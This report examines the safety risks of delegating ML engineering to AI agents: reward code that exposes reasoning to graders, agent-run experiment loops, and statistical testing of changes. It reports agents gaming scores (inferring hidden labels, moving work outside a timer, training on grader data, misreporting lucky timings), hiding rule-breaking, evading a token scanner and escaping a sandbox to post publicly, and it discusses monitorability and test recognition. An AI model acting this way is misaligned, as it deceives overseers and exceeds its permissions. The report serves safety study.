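| 8% | Claude Mythos Preview | 0.02% | 36 |
| 1.5% | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 22% | 199 |
| 0.01% | Upper limit for the earlier error in Opus 4.6 | 99% | About 30,000 |

A person could check 36 samples in an afternoon. Checking 30,000 by hand is unrealistic, but a program could search every grader input for text from the chain of thought.

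Auditors can also find errors with fewer samples by choosing them better. A mistake in one environment's code may affect every episode there, so a single sample from each environment could find it. With 1,000 environments, that means 1,000 samples instead of 30,000. Redwood recommends paying special attention to influential parts of training, such as the end. If an error affects 0.01 percent of all episodes, and all the affected episodes are in the last 1 percent of the run, it affects 1 percent of the episodes in that part. About 300 samples from there would give a 95 percent chance of finding it.

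These figures hold only if the person or program checking the samples recognises the fault. Redwood points out that Anthropic would have had to tell the auditor that the reward code must not see the reasoning. Without that instruction, a grader input containing the full transcript may look normal. Auditing before a run is also harder, because a developer may not yet have a representative sample of the environments.

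Redwood estimates that one person would have needed a few hours to find the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and about two weeks to build a process that catches most faulty environments before training. Redwood calls its account of what happened inside Anthropic speculative, and outsiders may underestimate such work. Even if the estimates are ten times too low, the work would be small for a company that trains frontier models.

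### Changing only the reasoning

An auditor can also test directly whether the reasoning affects the reward. Redwood Research describes a test in three steps:

1. Take a random set of finished episodes.
2. Change the chain of thought in each one and leave everything else as it was.
3. Run the reward code on both versions and compare the scores.

This checks whether R(c, a) = R(c′, a). If the reward code always gives the same score for the same input, any difference proves that the reasoning affects the score. A language model used as a grader may score the same transcript differently each time. The auditor therefore has to score some unchanged transcripts repeatedly and check whether changing the reasoning makes a larger difference than this random variation.

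Detecting a weak effect takes many comparisons. Suppose that repeated scores for the same transcript have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and that changing the reasoning lowers the score by one point in 1 percent of episodes. The average effect is then 0.01 points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level, an auditor would need about 39,000 pairs of scores.

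The test is much more sensitive when the auditor chooses the changes deliberately. In the coding example, the auditor could insert a sentence in which the model admits to copying the expected results. If the score falls from 8 to 3, a few pairs are enough to reveal the problem. The auditor can also test statements that a random sample might hardly contain, such as the model expressing a desire for power. But the test can miss a grader that reacts to something the auditor didn't think to try.

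Each check can find faults that the other misses. Reading the grader's input can show that the reasoning is exposed before it has affected any score. Changing the reasoning can reveal an indirect route, such as a program that summarises the whole transcript and gives the grader only the summary.

### Other ways in which reasoning becomes less readable

Preventing this one coding error would not guarantee readable reasoning. Developers often train new models on text from older ones, so an effect on one model's reasoning can pass to the next model's. Anthropic reports that, early in training, it trained Mythos Preview on transcripts from earlier models. Those models had learned from still older ones, some of which had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic had also filtered some of these transcripts with programs that could read the reasoning.

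This inheritance weakens the argument that engineering mistakes are easy to undo. Fixing the reward code protects later training runs, but it does not remove the effect from models that already learned from the faulty run, or from transcripts those models wrote.

Training on visible answers can also affect the hidden reasoning. A model that learns to sound harmless in its answers may start to do the same in its chain of thought. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do, largely because of how Anthropic trains them, but he does not think the accidental exposure was the main cause. Redwood Research warns companies and activists against focusing too much on accidental grading, because inheritance and this kind of spillover may matter more.

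Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied such influences at OpenAI using two indirect measures. The first, a model's ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning, improved with some architecture changes and as models became better at predicting text. The second, a model's ability to control what it writes in its chain of thought, could increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text from other models. Pachocki and colleagues caution that neither measure is the same as monitorability, but they expect reasoning to become harder to monitor as models improve. Ordinary engineering progress can therefore reduce monitorability even when the reward code is correct.

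OpenAI now evaluates monitorability during training as well as before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). This could catch a large decline earlier, but a rare omission could still not show up in the score.

### Whether delegation makes such errors more likely

None of these accounts attributes the faulty code to AI. Ziegler and colleagues say one of their own refactors caused the 2019 bug, and Anthropic does not say who or what wrote the code behind its error. Redwood Research suspects that many groups at Anthropic were building environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them for this mistake. The cases therefore illustrate the effects a small error in reward code can have, but they are not evidence that AI makes such errors more often than people.

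These coding errors show that deciding what to reward is not enough to control the reward. Anthropic did not intend to train against the reasoning of Mythos Preview, but errors in its code let this happen in up to 8 percent of episodes. A developer who delegates the reward code to AI as ordinary engineering therefore also delegates part of the control over what the model learns, even if people write every instruction to the graders.

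Redwood expects such errors to become more likely as AI takes over more of the development. It argues that current AI systems mainly try to do well in ways their training might have checked, so they are likely to miss a fault that no test covers. Redwood offers no experiment to support this prediction. AI could also make the checks easier, since an agent can inspect far more grader inputs than a person can, and OpenAI found its own error with an automated scan. But somebody first has to specify that the reasoning must not affect the reward. An agent told only to make an environment run and return sensible scores could do that and leave the error in place.

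## What AI agents do when they run the experiments

Older AutoML programs choose from options that a person listed in advance. The architecture search by Zoph and Le, for instance, could vary only the layers and connections of an image classifier. An AI agent that runs experiments edits the training program itself, so it can change anything that code can express, such as the optimizer, the number format, the order of the examples, or a part of the program that nobody thought of as a setting.

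Using an AI agent makes the search more powerful. Wen, Qiu and colleagues point out in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that an evolutionary search uses only a candidate's score, so it may abandon a good idea because one run failed. An agent can read the training log, find that the gradients exploded, change the settings and try again.

Using an agent also makes the search harder to supervise. Before an AutoML search, a developer who wants to keep a model's reasoning readable can leave latent reasoning off the list of options. An agent doesn't choose from a fixed list, so the developer has to write a rule against latent reasoning and check that the agent follows it. An agent may also gain access to the code or data used to compute the score, which a program that only picks filter sizes cannot do.

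### Karpathy's autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, built a small version of such a search, *autoresearch* (2026). It gives an agent a small language model to improve, in a loop of four steps:

1. The agent edits one file, which contains the model, the optimizer (Muon together with AdamW) and the training loop.
2. The program trains the model for exactly five minutes.
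3. It measures the model's loss on held-back text.
4. The agent keeps the edit if the loss fell, discards it if not, and starts again.

Karpathy confined the agent to editing one file, partly so that people could review its edits. A person writes the agent's instructions in a second file. A third file, which the agent is not supposed to touch, prepares the data and calculates the score. The agent runs about 12 experiments an hour on one GPU. The program had about 630 lines. Karpathy's joking preface about self-modifying code beyond human comprehension describes an imagined future.

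The score is the number of bits per byte,

bpb = −(1/B) Σ log₂ p(tᵢ)

where p(tᵢ) is the probability the model gave to each token of the text, and B is the length of the text in bytes. A model that gives a four-byte token a probability of 1/4 uses two bits for it, or 0.5 per byte. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens lets the agent compare models with different vocabularies, since longer tokens mean fewer but harder predictions. The score contains nothing about how the model behaves. The five-minute limit also favours designs that learn quickly, as early scoring did in architecture search.

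*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) describes a run in which the agent did 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that sped up training, a success rate of about 3 percent. Several corrected Karpathy's mistakes. He had set AdamW's running averages badly and had not tuned the weight decay schedule. According to gu-log's *AI agent started tuning hyperparameters on its own*, he had also left out a multiplier in the attention layers, which made the model's attention too diffuse.

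A simplified calculation shows why a missing multiplier matters. Attention gives each earlier word a matching score, and a softmax turns the scores into shares. Suppose normalisation keeps every score between −1 and 1. If one word out of 100 matches perfectly and scores 1 while the others score 0, it gets e/(e + 99), or less than 3 percent of the attention. If the program first multiplies all the scores by 10, the matching word gets more than 99 percent. A careful engineer would have made the same correction, and it doesn't look dangerous.

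### Whether the gains carried over to larger models

The agent found its 20 changes on a model with 12 layers. When Karpathy applied them to one with 24 layers, they cut training time by 11 percent, from 2.02 to about 1.8 hours. The leaderboard of *nanochat*, his larger training project, records this time, which is how long eight GPUs take to train a model that beats OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of benchmarks. Just before, people had cut it from 2.76 to 2.02 hours by switching to a different dataset, which saved more than three times as much time as the agent's 20 changes together.

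On the forum Hacker News, achierius and karpathy (2026) discussed whether the agent had done anything that ordinary tuning software could not. Karpathy pointed to a second round, which cut the time from 1.8 to 1.65 hours. He had told the agent to look for ideas in a related project, and it wrote new architecture code, including an extra skip connection. Some of the new code helped.

These gains carried over to a somewhat larger model, but that model is also tiny by current standards. Karpathy described doing the same at scale as "just engineering" and expects every leading developer to do it.

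Kahn reports that Karpathy expects the labs to have swarms of agents tune small models and then to move the most promising ideas to larger and larger ones. Any side effect of an idea would carry over to the larger models. Karpathy and his agent measured only loss, benchmark scores and time, so nobody knows whether the 20 changes had side effects.

METR (2026) classified the 77 record-breaking entries in the public speed contest that made Muon popular. Together, they cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43. The contest credits four of them to an AI agent working with a person. METR rated none of the four as a deep idea, but noted that recent human entries were similar. Shallow and moderate ideas still account for about 21 of the 31-fold speed-up. One agent found that the compiled program had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

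METR adds that the record leaves out failed attempts and that tricks found on a model with 124 million weights may not work on large ones. Some, such as Muon, do work on large models.

Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents enter a related contest in which they could change only the optimizer, schedules, initialisation and some hyperparameters. After about 10,000 runs, the agents reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, 2 percent fewer than the 2,990 in the best human entry. The choices they varied affect which of many equally good solutions a network learns, but the agents compared the results only by loss.

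Agents left alone can also lose track of their task. Cerebras, a chip company, asked one to reduce a program's memory use and found the next morning that it had spent twelve hours studying how few weights a model needs.

### Nine agents and a weak teacher

Wen and colleagues at Anthropic gave agents a research problem, weak-to-strong supervision, instead of a tuning job. In this problem, a strong model has to learn a task from a weaker model's labels, which are often wrong. The setup stands in for a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak teacher had 0.5 billion weights and the strong student 4 billion. In the main task, the student had to judge which of two chat answers people preferred.

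The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the accuracy the same student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the ceiling is 80 percent, a student with 70 percent accuracy has a PGR of 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best of these had a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel, reached 0.97 in five days. In the example above, these scores would mean accuracies of 64.6 and 79.4 percent. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use.

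The comparison favours the agents somewhat because they could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. They were therefore also using the test set to choose between methods, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually a little too high. But this noise probably explains at most a small part of so large a gap.

### How the agents gamed the score

Wen and colleagues had removed the correct labels from the agents' working environments and tried to remove giveaway patterns from the data. The agents still found four ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

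- They used shortcuts in the data. On maths problems, for example, the most common answer was often the correct one.
- They trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next generation.
- On coding problems, they ran the code to see whether it worked, so they needed neither the teacher nor the student.
- They worked out hidden test labels from changes in their own score.

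The last method uses only arithmetic to work out correct labels from changes in the score. With 1,000 test questions and a gap of 20 percentage points between teacher and ceiling, changing one answer moves the PGR by 0.005. If an agent changes one answer and the score rises, the new answer is correct. Repeating this for every question would take 1,001 submissions and give a perfect score. The agents did it for the five questions they were least sure about, which would add at most 0.025 to the PGR in this example.

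None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. They kept the agents' findings and code outside the sandboxes, where people could read how an agent had obtained its score. When the researchers fixed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten for hundreds of hours of work. Testing on questions from a different source, a standard safeguard, also failed on maths and coding, because methods that exploited patterns in the data still did well. The researchers therefore ran the main search on the chat data, which were harder to game, and used the other two tasks to test whether the methods transferred.

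In that test, the better of two methods developed on the chat data also worked on maths and coding, while the other worked only on maths. When the researchers tried a third method, with a PGR of 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production software, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they applied it badly, since they tried only one way of getting the model's preferences.

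### Moving the work outside the timer

AI agents can game even a metric as straightforward as speed. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test in which the model had to make a training program run faster. The model identified a function that the program called before the timer started and moved all the relevant computation into it, so the timed part only had to look up the result.

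Suppose the timed part takes 10 seconds and the model moves 9.9 seconds of work out of it. The measured speed-up is 10/0.1, or 100-fold, but the whole program takes as long as before. In another test, the model found the data that the grader used to check its forecasts and trained on that data. Anthropic had not seen either trick in these tests before, and it excluded the affected attempts from the scores. Its software checks every transcript for cheating, and people also checked the attempts with the highest scores.

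In a third case, which involved ordinary work, Mythos Preview optimised a program for a user, then ran about 160 more experiments, most of them reruns of identical code, and recorded a time of 7.473 microseconds as its new best. It put the typical time at 7.58 microseconds in its own notes. The record was about two standard deviations below that. If the noise follows a bell curve, there is about a 97 percent chance that at least one of 160 identical runs would be that fast.

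A developer would soon notice a fake speed-up, because training would still take as long. A false safety score is more dangerous, because the model may pass and go into use. The tendency to cheat varies with the model and its instructions. *Reward Hacking*, a page that summarises the system card, reports that Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5 percent of coding problems with no honest solution, and on 20 percent when told not to. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45 percent, and on 37.5 percent when told not to.

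### Where a program can check the answer

Agents have a good record on problems where a program can verify the whole result. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best-known example, and its results include faster GPU kernels, according to METR. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains how it works. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator. Language models propose edits, the system runs and scores the edited programs, and only correct programs with high scores go back into the pool for the next generation. The system therefore discards a fast kernel that gives wrong answers.

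Mathematics allows an even stricter check. Multiplying two large n-by-n matrices with the usual school method takes about n³ steps, and mathematicians want to know how far the exponent can fall. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), AlphaEvolve rewrote a program that uses known techniques to search for a smaller upper bound on the exponent. The researchers then converted the solution to fractions and recalculated everything in exact arithmetic, rounding each logarithm in the safe direction, so readers can accept the bound without trusting the agent or understanding its edits.

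A program can confirm that a new optimizer or architecture lowered the loss, but not that everything else about the model stayed acceptable.

### When the agents' metric is safety

Agents can also search for ways to make models safer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each problem, the agents tried to improve a small open model's scores on three to five safety benchmarks. They proposed training methods and data, then trained the model for about 30 minutes per attempt.

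For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a method closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

They then combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies k values and takes the k-th root. If a method closes 0.8 of the distance on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 0.53 but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore can't make up for neglecting one benchmark by doing well on the others.

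The agents' methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the distance, depending on the problem. For all ten problems, the best method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had not seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent on average, while proposals from six experienced researchers closed 20 percent. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their proposals and the agents' figures are the best of about 150 attempts.

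In another trial, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5's best method closed 65 percent of the distance, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. Both figures cover only these ten problems.

The choice of metric mattered here too, because the improvement did not generalise when Chen and colleagues had agents optimise a single benchmark. The researchers also rejected methods that harmed general ability, but they tested this with only three benchmarks and allowed for measurement error. If both models' scores have a margin of error of 3 points either way, a method could lower the score by 5 points and still pass. Anthropic acknowledges that accepted methods may have damaged abilities nobody measured, and that nobody tested whether the gains survive further reinforcement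 learning.

Cheating was rare but still occurred. One AI monitor read each method's code before it ran, and another compared the code with the agent's written description. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 transcripts, or 2.4 percent. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, some built training data to imitate a benchmark, and some hid that they had broken a rule. Anthropic believes it caught most cases because the model's reasoning still tends to reveal them. This safeguard would weaken if developers switched to an architecture that hides the reasoning.

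### Three sources of risk

An agent's experiments can leave a developer with a worse model for three different reasons, and the evidence for them is unequal.

An agent can follow its instructions honestly and still select a model that is worse in a way the metric doesn't measure. There is good evidence of this from older searches and from experiments on training settings, where it happened with robustness and refusals. The evidence for agents is indirect. Karpathy's and Prime Intellect's agents optimised loss or speed, and neither project tested the resulting models for safety. The closest result is from the August study, where optimising for a single benchmark failed.

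**The agent exploits the metric**, getting a high score without doing what the developer wanted. This is the best-documented risk, with cases from the weak-to-strong study, the Mythos Preview tests and the August study. The true rate may be higher, since these are only the cases that researchers caught.

None of these studies reports an agent deliberately sabotaging the model it was building, but experiments designed to catch cheating might miss careful sabotage.

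*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that even without sabotage, automated safety research could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. That argument is about research that is hard to judge, but an optimizer search scored only on loss has a similar weakness. An agent can truthfully report a lower loss and still hand over a model that refuses fewer harmful requests, so training agents to cheat less, as Anthropic apparently did between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, does not fix the problem.

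## How to test an engineering change before adopting it

A change that improves the search metric still needs a separate test before it goes into the next model. No developer appears to have published a standard procedure for this. The failures in architecture search, fine-tuning, compression and reward code suggest one with six steps:

1. Write down, before running anything, whether the change should leave every output the same. Otherwise an agent whose "faster kernel" alters the outputs could relabel it afterwards as an improvement to the model.
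2. If it should, run the old and new code on the same inputs, under the conditions of real use, and compare the numbers. For reward code, also check which parts of the transcript reach the grader.
3. If it should not, train several copies with and without the change, using different random seeds. Compare their behaviour on tests that played no part in the search, including harmless requests and open questions as well as harmful requests.
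4. Check that the tools for reading the model still work. A probe, for example, is a small classifier that detects something such as deception from a model's internal activations. After a change of optimizer or architecture, engineers have to measure the probe's accuracy again on cases where they know the answer.
5. Repeat the comparison on larger models, moving up only after the smaller ones pass.
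6. Keep the old code and weights, and record which later models and datasets depend on the change.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

Suppose a change raises the attack success rate (ASR) from p₁ to p₂. Researchers usually accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level) and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of a chosen size (the power). Each model then has to answer about

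n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

prompts. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For a rise from 5 to 7 percent, this is 7.84 × 0.1126 / 0.0004, or about 2,200.

| ASR before | ASR after | Prompts per model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 5% | 7% | 2,200 |
| 5% | 6% | 8,150 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |

Kim and colleagues measured attack success rate (ASR) with 520 prompts. A test of that size would miss a rise from 5 to 7 percent about three times in four. The last row of the table, a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, matters for rare but serious misconduct because it means 1,000 more harmful answers per million harmful requests.

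The formula assumes that the two models answer separate sets of prompts. Giving both the same prompts can reduce the number, because only prompts with different verdicts count. If the new model starts complying with a share b of the prompts and stops complying with a share c, the number needed is about

n = 7.84 × (b + c) / (b − c)²

If an attack succeeds only after the change on 3 percent of prompts (b) and only before it on 1 percent (c), the attack success rate (ASR) still rises by two points, but about 780 prompts are enough to detect the rise. This reduction in sample size disappears if many verdicts flip in both directions, as they did in some compressed models.

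### Why one training run is not enough

Testing on more prompts makes the comparison between two particular models more precise. It does not show whether the engineering change caused the difference, because another training run with the same settings might have given a different result.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how large this effect can be. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights and a Mistral model with 7 billion on the harmless Dolly and Alpaca datasets. They repeated each run with five seeds, saved a copy after each of five epochs, and counted how many of 440 harmful requests each copy fulfilled. In the most extreme case, two Llama copies that differed only in their seed fulfilled 73 percent and 82 percent of the requests after four epochs on Dolly.

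An engineer who had also changed the learning rate between those two runs would have found a statistically significant difference and probably blamed the learning rate. A nine-point range among five runs suggests a standard deviation s of about 4 points. To detect a difference of d points between the averages of two versions, a developer needs about

2 × 7.84 × (s/d)²

training runs of each version. That is about 60 runs for a two-point difference and 10 for a five-point one. Most comparisons would need fewer, since the spread was usually smaller.

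Some of the variation came from testing rather than training. Chat models normally choose their words partly at random, so Fraser and colleagues got different scores when they tested the same model five times. One model refused an insulting request on one attempt and fulfilled it on another. Scores varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals, so fine-tuning both weakened refusals and made the damage harder to measure.

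Despite this noise, fine-tuning made every group of models more harmful than the original. The researchers also had the Llama model answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions and then trained it on its own answers. This did much less damage, which suggests that most of the damage came from the new content rather than from fine-tuning itself. The data were the main influence, as expected under the low-risk argument, but changing the seed still altered the results enough to mislead anyone who compared single runs.

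### Testing hundreds of changes

An agent can propose hundreds of changes, and testing more changes produces more false alarms. If 400 changes have no effect on ASR and a developer tests each at the 5 percent level, about 20 will look significant by chance, about ten of them as increases. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5 percent. But detecting a rise in ASR from 5 to 7 percent then takes about 6,200 prompts per model instead of 2,200.

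A strict threshold makes small harms easier to miss. Suppose a developer adopts 20 changes that each raise the ASR by 0.2 percentage points. Together they raise it from 5 to 9 percent. Even without the correction, a test with 2,200 prompts has only about a 5 percent chance of flagging any given change as harmful. Reliably detecting the effect of one change would take about 190,000 prompts, but fewer than 650 are enough to detect the combined increase.

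A developer should compare each new version with a fixed earlier one as well as with its immediate predecessor. Comparing only successive versions can let every change pass while the model gets steadily worse.

### When the safety test becomes a search metric

Suppose 100 versions of a model all have a true ASR of 5 percent. A developer measures each on 2,200 prompts and picks the one with the lowest score. That version's measured ASR would be about 3.8 percent by chance alone, but about 5 percent on new prompts, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

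If developers reuse the same safety-test prompts, they may keep changes that help only on those prompts. The safety test then works as part of the search metric, even if the agent never sees it and nobody added it to the score. Developers need a second set of tests that they use only for the final decision and replace after a few uses, even when they have deliberately made safety part of the search's objective.

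*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related error that OpenAI researchers found in their own monitorability tests. In the intervention tests, a model answers each problem 30 times with a hint or other change and 30 times without it. OpenAI had kept only the problems on which the intervention seemed to make the behaviour in question more common. Even if an intervention has no effect, about half of the problems pass this filter by chance. A stricter filter removes most of them, but the measured effects on those that remain are exaggerated because they passed only by chance.

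The researchers now use 60 percent of the answers to select the problems and the other 40 percent to calculate the score, so lucky results in the first group don't inflate the score. This changed how they interpreted a test for sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately gives wrong answers. The old method had shown monitorability dropping late in a large reinforcement learning run. With the new method, fewer than a tenth of the problems qualified from about step 600 onward, too few to report a score. The model was hardly sandbagging any more, and the monitor had seemed to fail because it was being applied to ordinary mistakes. A developer who trusted the old score might have rejected a training run without good reason.

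### What safety tests can miss

The result can also depend on which safety test a developer picks. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a Llama model with 8 billion weights that was fine-tuned on school maths. Fine-tuning made the model clearly less harmful on SORRY-Bench, the test that Fraser and colleagues used, but more harmful on BeaverTails-Intent. In the 2026 study, harmfulness generally fell as training went on, whereas Fraser and colleagues found that it rose or stayed the same. A developer should therefore use several tests and decide in advance what to do if the results conflict.

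A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Suppose it complies with 10 percent of harmful requests in ordinary use but with none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises half of the test prompts, its measured ASR is 5 percent. If an engineering change then helps it recognise 80 percent of them, the measured ASR falls to 2 percent, even though the model's behaviour in ordinary use hasn't changed. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends tracking how often models recognise tests and setting thresholds for blocking a run. One way to track this is to look for mentions of a test in the chain of thought, which requires the reasoning to stay readable.

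Some failures appear only in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on a task for very long periods, and to which OpenAI had to pause internal access after it behaved in ways that existing tests had not covered. In one case, the model split a login token into fragments to get past a scanner that would have blocked it. OpenAI built new tests from these failures and found that doing better on them led to safer behaviour in use. It concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", and combines testing with limited, monitored use.

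### Looking for differences nobody expected

Model diffing compares two models and looks for any systematic difference between them. It suits an engineering change whose side effects nobody can predict, because ordinary safety tests measure only properties that somebody thought of in advance.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compares two ways to find differences in how two models behave without access to their weights. Both methods give the two models the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. In the simpler method, a language model describes how the two answers to each prompt differ, a program groups similar descriptions, and a language model turns each group into a hypothesis, such as "the new model gives fewer warnings". In the other method, a third model reads all the answers, and a sparse autoencoder breaks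 that model's activations into interpretable features to show which ones appear more often for one model's answers than for the other's. The simpler method was competitive with the other, so a developer can start without special interpretability tools.

Engineers can also compare two models' internal activations with a crosscoder, which learns from both models at once and separates the features they share from those that only one has. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the method to models with different architectures, where engineers can't simply compare activations position by position. According to the paper, this is a first step towards finding "unknown unknowns", and engineers have to confirm any findings with other methods.

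Diffing is poor at finding rare behaviour. If a new model does something harmful in one conversation in 1,000, there is a 37 percent chance that it never happens in 1,000 prompts, and a single case would not form a group. Diffing can still suggest hypotheses, which engineers should then check on new prompts, because some differences in the original 1,000 will be due to chance.

### Larger models and a way back

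A side effect may appear only above a certain size, so the procedure repeats the comparison on larger models. OpenAI did something similar in August 2026, when it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained and evaluated models at a smaller scale, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Its concerns were cybersecurity and alignment in general rather than a single engineering change.

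Comparing a new model with its predecessor can also stop a release. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done and more often went ahead without permission. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning. OpenAI would then not have to start from scratch. However, comparing finished models does not show which of the many changes between them caused the decline.

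A change is harder to reverse once other people have built on it. In an internal test, OpenAI's long-running model worked on the public training contest that Prime Intellect's agents later entered. It invented PowerCool, a new schedule for lowering the learning rate. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions were to post publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, then posted on GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record entries cite it, including one that Prime Intellect's agents submitted. PowerCool may be harmless, but nobody could now remove it from all the work that uses it. The same can happen inside a company once later models depend on a change.

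### What developers and governments require

As of late November 2026, no developer or government appears to have published a rule that sorts engineering changes by risk. Existing rules and proposals mostly cover whole training runs or finished models.

The closest proposal is OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation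 or nuclear power.

Some of the guidelines listed by The Indian Express directly concern engineering, such as hiding the chain of thought from automated graders, checking training data by hand as well as with agents, and keeping tamper-proof records of what agents did. A monitoring system should also be able to pause a run automatically. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they wouldn't apply to a new optimizer for pre-training or a compressed copy of a model for customers.

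In November, OpenAI said it requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release. Many engineering changes can accumulate between the two reviews. OpenAI's legally required risk assessments start even later, because they apply to externally deployed models and only in some cases to internal ones, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* adds that OpenAI must revise a model's safety report if further training changes its capabilities. By that description, a change that weakened refusals without changing capabilities might not require a revision.

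Governments have so far relied on advice. On 16 October, three US agencies published voluntary practices that include a structured risk assessment before a training run, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The practices mainly address agents that break out of their limits, and an optimizer that quietly weakens refusals would not count as such an incident. Britain's AI Security Institute says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge during development itself, but it does not seek to mandate requirements. A month later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed controls on training and independent verification of safety claims among the gaps in British regulation.

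Outside experts may soon be able to check some changes. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, who can receive model checkpoints, source code and training data. One, Apollo Research, will examine whether training gave models an incentive to work against their developers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. The agreements don't focus on engineering, but an assessor with checkpoints from before and after a change could run the comparisons described above.

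### Whether testing costs more than it protects

One objection is that testing every change would take more effort than the protection justifies, since most changes are harmless and agents make them faster than anyone can review them. Testing also delays useful work, and false alarms lead developers to reject good changes, including some that would have made a model safer. OpenAI acknowledges that its requirements slow its releases.

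Testing on many prompts takes little compute compared with training. Running five copies each of two versions on 2,200 prompts produces 22,000 answers. At 500 tokens each, that is 11 million tokens, whereas even small research models train on billions. Repeated training is more expensive, but still affordable for fine-tuning. Fraser and colleagues paid OpenAI $37.95 to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini once on Dolly, so five seeds would cost about $190. Nobody can repeat the pre-training of a frontier model five times to measure the effect of one setting. For pre-training, developers must rely on repeated runs of small models and a single comparison at full size, which leaves real uncertainty.

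A developer can also run far fewer tests than the AI runs experiments. Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments but kept only 20 changes, and a developer could test those 20 together. If the batch fails, the developer can split it in half and test each half, and five rounds are enough to isolate one harmful change among 20. Splitting doesn't work when many changes each do a little harm. The developer then has to reject the whole batch or accept the known harm.

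The objection is therefore right about running the full procedure on every experiment, but much weaker against testing each batch that a developer wants to keep. It is also stronger where faults are easy to repair. Guo and colleagues restored lost refusals with as few as ten safety examples, so a missed fault in fine-tuning may be easy to fix if a later test finds it, whereas fixing one in the architecture of a large model may mean training the model again.
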